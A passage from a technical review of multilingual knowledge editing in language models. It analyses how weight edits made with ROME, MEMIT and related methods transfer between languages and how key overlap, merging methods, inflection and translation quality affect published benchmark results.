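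Choosing the layers by form made more difference to the instances, adding 13.34 points in Qwen2-7B and 4.92 in Llama-3-8B. This gain may come from keeping the edits apart, rather than from the model storing instances in the middle layers. When all three edits go into the same matrices, their keys come from the same name and their values can interfere with each other. Moving the instance to other layers puts it in a separate matrix, which could help wherever the knowledge is stored. Wang and colleagues could test this by swapping the layers, with the instances in the early ones and the formulas in the middle. If the swapped version did as well, the benefit would come from keeping the edits apart.

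The geometric mean also shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has learned a rule. The altered rule replaces √(ab) with √(a + b), and the edit includes the instance √(16 + 9) = 5. To test it, the researchers asked GPT-J for the geometric mean of 12 and 13. The model substituted the new numbers correctly and answered 5, but 12 + 13 is also 25, so this was the answer it had just learned. Using 12 and 24 would have required a new answer, 6. The edit also affected the arithmetic mean, whose name ends in the same token. When asked for the arithmetic mean's formula, the model began to write about the geometric mean.

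## Facts in languages other than English

Someone who edits a fact in English would usually want the model's Spanish and Chinese answers to change too, while someone who works in Hindi may only want an edit made in Hindi to work in Hindi. These tasks can fail for different reasons. An English edit may work perfectly in English but leave the Chinese answers unchanged. An edit within Hindi may fail because of Hindi grammar, a bad translation, or the model's limited Hindi.

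### What should carry over

An English edit can change a Spanish answer only if the Spanish prompt produces a key that overlaps with the edited key and the new value leads the model to output the Spanish word for the new object.

Personal names often meet the condition on the key. "Carl Sagan" is spelled the same in English and Spanish, so it has the same tokens, and the two keys are identical if the name opens the prompt in both languages. In Russian the name is "Карл Саган", which shares no tokens with the English form. The keys then overlap only if the model has turned both spellings into similar vectors by the edited layer, as with a nickname in English. Tokens can also differ between languages that share an alphabet, since "Germany" is "Deutschland" in German. Whether an edit transfers should therefore depend more on the name than on the pair of languages.

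The condition on the value is harder to predict. ROME searches for a value that makes the English word "Munich" more probable, while a Spanish answer needs "Múnich". *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) studied recall in ten languages and concluded that models represent subjects and relations in a multilingual way but extract the object in a language-specific way. If so, a value that encodes the city could produce the right word in either language. But the search may find a value that only makes the English word more probable.

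*Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its method, LangEdit, can spread to languages in which no edits were made. In its example, an English edit changes Carl Sagan's employer to the BBC, and the test is a Spanish question about where he worked. Sagan's name is the same in both languages, so the key should carry over here.

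### English and Catalan

Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, related transfer directly to the subject's tokens. They machine-translated 11,229 CounterFact records into Catalan, with human supervision, and used MEMIT to write 1,000 facts at a time into Àguila-7B, a model based on Falcon-7B. The table gives three measures. One is the average lead, which is the new object's probability minus the old one's, in percentage points. The other two are in per cent.

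| Edited in | Tested in | New object beats old | Average lead | New object is top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 98.4 | 61.5 | 78.8 |
| English | Catalan | 88.9 | 40.9 | 57.7 |
| Catalan | Catalan | 97.4 | 67.0 | 82.6 |
| Catalan | English | 88.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 |

An edit made in one language scores only about nine points lower in the other by the usual measure, but the losses are much larger by stricter measures. After an edit in Catalan, the new object was the model's top answer in English less than half the time.

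To compare names, Tamayo and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens two names share divided by the number of distinct tokens in both:

J = |English tokens ∩ Catalan tokens| / |English tokens ∪ Catalan tokens|

They compared subjects whose tokens were identical in both languages (J = 1) with subjects that shared at most half their tokens (J ≤ 0.5). When the tokens were identical, the new object still usually beat the old one in the other language, but its lead shrank noticeably. When J was 0.5 or less, both its success rate and its lead fell sharply.

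This supports the prediction about keys, but the smaller lead at J = 1 suggests that the value matters too. If the same name opens both prompts, the edited matrix receives the same key and returns the same value in both languages, so the answer must weaken after that point. A value fitted to an English continuation may be worse at producing a Catalan one, though Tamayo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

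The Jaccard index is also only a rough proxy for key overlap, because it ignores token order. Suppose each word is one token. "University of Barcelona" and "Universitat de Barcelona" share one of five distinct tokens, so J is 0.2, although both end in "Barcelona", the token from which MEMIT takes the key. "Picasso Museum" and "Museu Picasso" have a higher J of 0.33 but end in different tokens. Names that change in translation also tend to belong to places, institutions and works rather than people, and facts about these might transfer less well for other reasons. Sorting the same edits by whether the last token matches, or by measured key overlap, would be a more precise test.

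### What the attention heads add

Tamayo and colleagues also propose MEMAT, an addition to MEMIT. After the MEMIT edit, they train a small classifier on each attention head's output to distinguish statements with the new object from statements with the old one. The classifiers for the best heads reached about 80% accuracy, even when the statements were in a different language from the edit. MEMAT then adds a learned vector to the output of the 16 best heads.

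Using only Catalan versions of the facts, MEMAT raised the new object's average lead in English from 31.9 to 39.0 points. Learning the head vectors from English versions raised it to 43.8, but that result is not purely transfer from Catalan, because this version trained on the English facts.

When head vectors learned on a different set of Catalan facts were reused, the new object's lead in English rose to 42.2 points, more than with vectors learned on the edited facts themselves. The reused vectors can't contain the new facts, so they must have a more general effect. They also increased the correct answer's lead for neighbouring subjects in English, from 6.6 to 9.9 points. MEMAT therefore seems to widen the lead of whichever answer the model already favours. It did little for edits that had failed to transfer, raising the share of facts for which the new object beat the old one in English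 only from 88.8% to 89.8%.

### Twelve languages in 2023

An early test covered many more languages. Wang, Haddow and Birch (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing*, translated 743 zsRE questions into eleven languages and edited Llama-2-7B with ROME. They compared it with IKE and with their own method, ReMaKE, which looks up the relevant new fact in a multilingual store and adds it to the prompt. The table's version of ReMaKE also adds 16 bilingual examples to the prompt. Scores are the percentage of answers that match exactly. The unedited model scored at most 1.21% in any language.

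| Other language | ROME, from English | IKE, from English | ReMaKE, from English | ROME, into English | IKE, into English | ReMaKE, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 16.02 | 51.49 | 81.70 | 37.55 | 55.45 | 90.17 |
| French | 10.09 | 43.39 | 73.35 | 32.57 | 46.38 | 86.41 |
| Czech | 10.77 | 50.34 | 75.10 | 16.96 | 57.67 | 87.89 |
| Vietnamese | 4.31 | 40.02 | 68.37 | 4.85 | 41.85 | 84.66 |
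| Turkish | 1.21 | 39.44 | 70.79 | 3.90 | 40.31 | 82.10 |
| Russian | 0.13 | 3.86 | 62.58 | 1.35 | 52.36 | 82.91 |
| Chinese | 1.21 | 6.36 | 54.78 | 0.94 | 20.54 | 72.14 |
| Thai | 0.13 | 3.18 | 32.44 | 0.00 | 2.03 | 49.26 |

With ROME, English edits scored 68.91% when tested in English, but less than a quarter of that even when tested in German. ROME's transfer between English and Russian, Chinese or Thai was close to zero in both directions, as key overlap predicts when the script changes.

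Turkish and Vietnamese are harder to explain. Both use the Latin alphabet and keep many foreign names unchanged, yet ROME's edits hardly transferred to them. Turkish adds suffixes to names, which could change the key, but Vietnamese doesn't. The English value may have done little to help the model produce a Vietnamese answer, or the Vietnamese words before the name may have changed the key. Wang and colleagues did not examine the keys.

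The prompt-based methods help show which failures come from weight editing. When the edit was in Russian and the question in English, ROME scored 1.35% and IKE scored 52.36%. The model could therefore use a fact stated in Russian to answer in English, but ROME's edit did not make it do so. When the edit was in English and the question in Russian, IKE also did badly, so ROME's key is not the only cause of its 0.13% score. The model also had trouble giving the answer in Russian. ReMaKE scored 19.78% with English examples in the prompt and 62.58% with bilingual examples.

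With IKE, the model could have copied the new answer without checking whom the question was about, so IKE's success doesn't show that the model recognised the name in both languages. IKE changed the model's answers to at least 94% of unrelated questions in every language except English, which suggests that the model often did something like this. ReMaKE uses a separate retriever to match questions to edits, and it left at least 93.9% of answers to unrelated questions unchanged.

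### Facts written first in Chinese

Translated benchmarks mostly contain facts that matter to English speakers. *CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) starts from Chinese instead. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote facts in Chinese along with English versions, using separate instructions for 24 subject areas. After duplicates were removed and reviewers checked the answers and the English, 1,010 of about 1,100 records remained. The largest area is Chinese literature, with 10.1% of the records. Not all the facts are about China. The sample record, for example, changes the main form of the economy in medieval Europe from the manorial system to industrial manufacturing. The control questions come from zsRE.

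Hu and colleagues wrote 1,000 facts into each model in Chinese, in English or in both. Their transfer score compares the accuracies in the two languages. Judging by the figures, it divides the lower one by the higher one. For MEMIT, in per cent:

| Model | Edited in | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in English | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Chinese | 63.21 | 19.55 | 30.93 |
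| Llama-3-8B | English | 44.42 | 75.47 | 58.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | Both | 63.21 | 72.73 | 86.91 |
| Qwen2-7B | Chinese | 67.56 | 22.36 | 33.10 |
| Qwen2-7B | English | 46.60 | 80.69 | 57.75 |
| Qwen2-7B | Both | 63.92 | 82.13 | 77.83 |

The transfer scores suggest that English edits transfer to Chinese about twice as well as Chinese edits transfer to English. But the score is a ratio of the accuracies in the two languages, so it can be high even when both are low. For example, Chinese edits to Qwen2-7B with AlphaEdit have a transfer score of 99.35% because accuracy was about 17% in both languages.

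The asymmetry may not be real either. Hu and colleagues give no scores for the unedited models, but their PMET results are a rough substitute. In Llama-3-8B, PMET scored between 41.8% and 43.2% in Chinese and between 19.5% and 19.9% in English, whichever language the edits were in. It evidently installed very little, so an unedited model would probably score about the same. (The measure gives credit for individual tokens, so a wrong answer can score above zero.) MEMIT's cross-language scores are almost the same as PMET's, at 44.42% in Chinese and 19.55% in English. If the unedited model would also score about this much, practically nothing transferred in either direction, and Chinese just has the higher starting score. The Chinese version of Llama-2-7B in the same study shows the same pattern.

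### What perpendicular edits show about storage

Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes that MEMIT edits made to layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, treating each change as one long vector. The cosine similarity between the Chinese and English changes was 0.027 to 0.042, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. They conclude that the model stores its knowledge of the two languages in separate subspaces.

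The mathematics of a rank-one edit allows another explanation. Such an edit adds a matrix uwᵀ to the weights, where u is the change in the output and w is C⁻¹k*, apart from scale. The similarity between two edits is the product of two cosines:

cos(Δ₁, Δ₂) = cos(u₁, u₂) × cos(w₁, w₂)

Suppose the Chinese and English edits make the same change to the output, so the cosine between u₁ and u₂ is 1. If the two names have nearly perpendicular keys, with a cosine of 0.03 between w₁ and w₂, the similarity between the edits is still only 0.03. A low similarity is therefore consistent with both separate knowledge in each language and shared knowledge that the model reaches by different names. Summing the matrices from a batch of 1,000 edits doesn't remove this ambiguity.

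The study also lacks a control within one language. Most pairs of English subjects have a key overlap near zero, so edits to "Lionel Messi" and "La Pulga" might be almost as perpendicular as edits in Chinese and English, but that would not show that English has two separate stores of knowledge. The choice of layer also matters, since Hu and colleagues picked layer 12 because the two languages differed most there among the four layers they examined.

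One of their other measures even suggests some sharing. They listed the neurons that each edit changed most and found a Jaccard index of up to 0.32 between lists. At that maximum, two lists of equal length share about 48% of their neurons. If each list contains the top 5% of neurons, as in their test of combined edits, chance alone would give about 5%. But the shared neurons may be ones that any edit changes a lot, and the same control would show whether they are.

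When the researchers edited in both languages at once, the combined change was nearly the sum of the separate ones, with a cosine similarity above 0.976. This follows from MEMIT's formula if the keys don't overlap. With the Chinese keys in K₁ and the English keys in K₂, the combined update is exactly the sum of the two whenever

K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₂ = 0

The sum is therefore further evidence that the keys are separate, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is stored separately. In practice, an editor can install a fact in both languages and get about the same accuracy in each as from separate edits. Damage also carries over: Mistral-7B's accuracy in Chinese was 33.85% after English edits, but 6.99% after Chinese edits and 6.73% after edits in both languages.

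Evidence about how facts are stored has to come from other experiments. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) blocked attention from a prompt's last token to the subject and the relation, and found that information from both moves to the last token in layers 10 to 20, in English and in other languages. Similar processing is compatible with shared facts but doesn't prove that the languages share them. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* provides more direct evidence. It replaced internal vectors from one language with those from another, and its results favour shared representations of subjects and relations. So an edit made in English could fail to reach Chinese even though both languages use much of the same knowledge.

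### Adding up edits from twelve languages

If an edit made in one language doesn't transfer to others, an editor can write the fact into the model in every language. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, did this for 700 facts in 12 languages. They computed a separate update for each language and tried several ways of combining the updates. In the versions with shared keys, the matrix that MEMIT inverts to compute each language's update includes the keys of all 12 languages. TSVM, one of the ways of combining updates, keeps only the strongest directions of each update and makes them perpendicular to one another before adding them up. The table shows MEMIT's results in per cent, averaged over the edited questions, rewordings, unrelated questions and questions that need one further step of reasoning.

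| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Average | 46.17 | 47.77 |
| TSVM | 55.44 | 55.52 |
| Sum, shared keys | 59.62 | 61.00 |
| Average, shared keys | 39.22 | 41.58 |
| TSVM, shared keys | 50.29 | 55.28 |
| Each language edited on its own | 63.85 | 67.09 |

The plain sum destroyed the models, probably because the keys overlapped. A single MEMIT edit moves the output by a fraction a/(1 + a) of the intended change, which is 0.91 at a = 10. If a name has the same key in all 12 languages and the updates all push in the same direction, their sum moves the output by 12 × 0.91, or about 10.9 times the intended change. With shared keys, the total is instead 12a/(1 + 12a), or 0.99. If the 12 keys didn't overlap, the plain sum would also be safe, at 0.91 for each language.

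The score of zero therefore suggests that keys from many of the languages overlap. This is compatible with the perpendicular edits in Chinese and English. Nine of the 12 languages use the Latin alphabet, so many names have the same tokens in those languages, and too large a change to the keys for those names could also damage the model's answers in Chinese and Thai.

The same arithmetic explains why averaging with shared keys did poorly. At a = 10, averaging moves the output by only about 0.08 of the intended change, so its 39.22% in Llama is probably close to the unedited model's score. By that estimate, the sum with shared keys achieves about 83% of the improvement from separate edits. With AlphaEdit in Qwen, however, the sum with shared keys scored 53.65%, below TSVM's 58.17%, and both were far below the 68.52% for separate edits. No method matched separate edits in any of the four combinations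 of model and editor.

Another key collision may cause part of the remaining gap. If a German name has the same key in English and German but the answers are "Munich" and "München", MEMIT writes a compromise between the two values, as it does for John Smith's sport and country. Fitting one value to the answers in all 12 languages might help, but Lee and colleagues did not try it.

### How grammar changes the key

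An edit can also miss some forms of a name within one language. In Russian, Moscow is "Moskva" as the subject of a sentence, "Moskvy" in "the mayor of Moscow" and "Moskve" in "in Moscow". The name's last token may differ in each form, so an edit made with one form affects the others only as far as their keys overlap.

Languages that add separate suffixes could be easier to edit facts in. "Messi's club" in Turkish is "Messi'nin kulübü". If the tokenizer splits the word after "Messi", an editor can take the key there, before the model has read the suffix, and the same key will work with any ending. If the editor marks the whole word as the subject, the key comes from the end of "nin", which many other names also have. In Russian, the ending replaces the final vowel of "Moskva", so the full name can't be separated from its ending in this way. An editor could include every form of a name in a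 MEMIT batch, as with aliases, but each fact would then need several keys.

Word order also affects the key. English speakers can say either "Messi's mother tongue" or "the mother tongue of Messi", while Turkish and Chinese normally put Messi first. Dong and colleagues found, in the case of John Smith, that a relation can enter the key only if it comes before the name. An edit and a question in different languages may therefore have different keys even when the name is identical. Moving the edit to the relation's last token wouldn't avoid this, because the relation's words also change with the language.

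*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), another study of English, provides less direct evidence. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, blocking attention from the last token to the relation lowered the answer's probability more when the relation came before the subject. But in those prompts the relation also occupies the first position, which has a special role in these models regardless of the word there.

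These effects of case endings and word order on editing are inferences from how the key works. None of the multilingual studies here tested whether an edit still worked when only the ending of a name, or only the word order, changed.

### Editing in European and Indian languages

Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Boundaries*, come closest to testing edits within individual languages. They used Google Translate to put about 550 edits each from CounterFact and zsRE into seven languages, then tested the models in each language, both after editing in that language and after editing in English. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact prompts for which the output contained the new answer. The results for the European languages are from Mistral-7B, and those for each Indian language are from a model built for that language.

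| Language | ROME, edited in the same language | MEMIT, same language | ROME, edited in English | MEMIT, edited in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83 | 73 | 50 | 54 |
| Spanish | 81 | 78 | 57 | 56 |
| Italian | 86 | 80 | 47 | 44 |
| French | 83 | 79 | 49 | 51 |
| Hindi | 2 | 45 | 56 | 2 |
| Tamil | 12 | 48 | 0 | 1 |
| Kannada | 21 | 14 | 1 | 0 |

Both methods work fairly well on the edited prompt in the four European languages. Edits made in English transfer to those languages about half the time, but almost never to Tamil or Kannada.

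The Hindi figures for ROME are strange. An edit in Hindi almost always failed, while an edit in English worked in Hindi 56% of the time. MEMIT showed the opposite pattern, and on zsRE, ROME scored 3% both ways. The first two ROME figures may have been swapped, so they are weak evidence until someone repeats the test.

Banerjee and colleagues partly attribute the failures to inflection in languages such as Tamil, which build words from many endings. But inflection can't easily explain failures on the edited prompt itself, because the name has the same ending as in the edit and the key should be almost the same. ROME's 12% score in Tamil is more likely due to a poor value, unsuitable settings for that model, or answers with many tokens, which have more chances to go wrong.

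Inflection should matter more for rewordings, where the name may take a different ending. ROME's score fell from over 80% to 28% or 29% on rewordings in all four European languages. But such a drop is not evidence that inflection is the cause, because ROME also fell in English, which has hardly any case endings. In a merged model the researchers also tested, it scored 73% on edited English prompts and 35% on rewordings.

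Comparing the languages also means comparing different models, and no scores show what each model knew before editing. When Banerjee and colleagues merged the three Indian models into one, edits in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada succeeded at most 7% of the time when tested in the same language, while MEMIT's English edits succeeded 95% of the time. Both methods can write facts into the merged model, so the difficulty must lie with those languages or the prompts in them.

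### Ungrammatical prompts and weak recall

A poor translation can lower even an unedited model's score. Many benchmarks translate a template such as "[X] was born in [Y]" once and then insert names in their dictionary form. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, give the example of the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. The Russian template uses the masculine form of "was born" for her, and "Stockholm" lacks the case ending it needs.

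They used unedited Llama-2-7B to compare such templates with full sentences from Google Translate. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model ranked the right answer above up to 50 wrong ones.

| Language | Template | Full-sentence translation |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2 | 58.6 |
| Czech | 57.9 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian | 48.8 | 52.5 |
| Croatian | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| Spanish | 72.5 | 72.5 |
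| Danish | 56.8 | 64.0 |
| Vietnamese | 58.7 | 76.5 |
| Indonesian | 54.7 | 78.6 |
| Chinese | 2.0 | 5.9 |

Full sentences helped in seven of the nine languages. The largest gains were in Vietnamese and Indonesian, which have little inflection, so correct word endings can't be the main reason for them. Semenov and Sennrich attribute those gains to better translations of the relation. The Czech template had used the word for financial capital instead of capital city, and correcting this raised the score for naming a country's capital from 52% to 89%. Google Translate also sometimes added helpful details, such as stating that a title belonged to a film.

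These errors affect edits differently. A wrong case ending on Kovalevskaya's name changes the key, but in a left-to-right model a wrong verb form after the name does not, though it may make the answer less likely. Templates also always insert the name in its dictionary form, so its tokens stay the same across prompts. An editing benchmark built from templates could therefore understate recall and hide the problems inflection causes for edits.

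A prompt's grammar can also reveal the answer. In one of Tamayo and colleagues' Catalan records, the edit changes a musician's instrument from guitar to piano. Guitar takes the article "la" and piano takes "el", so any prompt that ends in one of these articles favours the instrument that matches it. To deal with this, the researchers made two versions of each Catalan prompt.

Verb-final languages pose a further problem because the answer comes before the verb. The Hindi word order is "Messi's mother tongue Spanish is". A prompt translated from "Messi's mother tongue is" may end with the verb, where a Hindi sentence would normally stop, and cutting a sentence off before the answer can remove the words that express the relation. Semenov and Sennrich raise this problem for Hindi, Turkish and Japanese, and Tamil and Kannada are also verb-final. It might explain some of the low CounterFact scores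 in Banerjee and colleagues' study, but not all of them, since the zsRE prompts are questions and MEMIT did worse on those (20% in Hindi and 16% in Tamil).

A model that gives the wrong answer before the edit may still have the fact but fail to retrieve it. *Paths Not Taken* found that putting five examples in the prompt improved recall significantly in all the languages it tested. Weak knowledge of a language could also harm an edit if the model doesn't combine an unfamiliar name's tokens into a vector distinctive enough to serve as the key.

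A test that separates these causes would need sentences checked by native speakers and a record of the model's answers before the edit. Researchers could then edit a Russian fact with the name in one grammatical case, ask about it in another, and measure the overlap between the two keys. As a control, they could put the new fact in the prompt. If the model answered correctly with the fact in the prompt but not after the edit, and failures became more common as the overlap fell, the case ending would be the likely cause.
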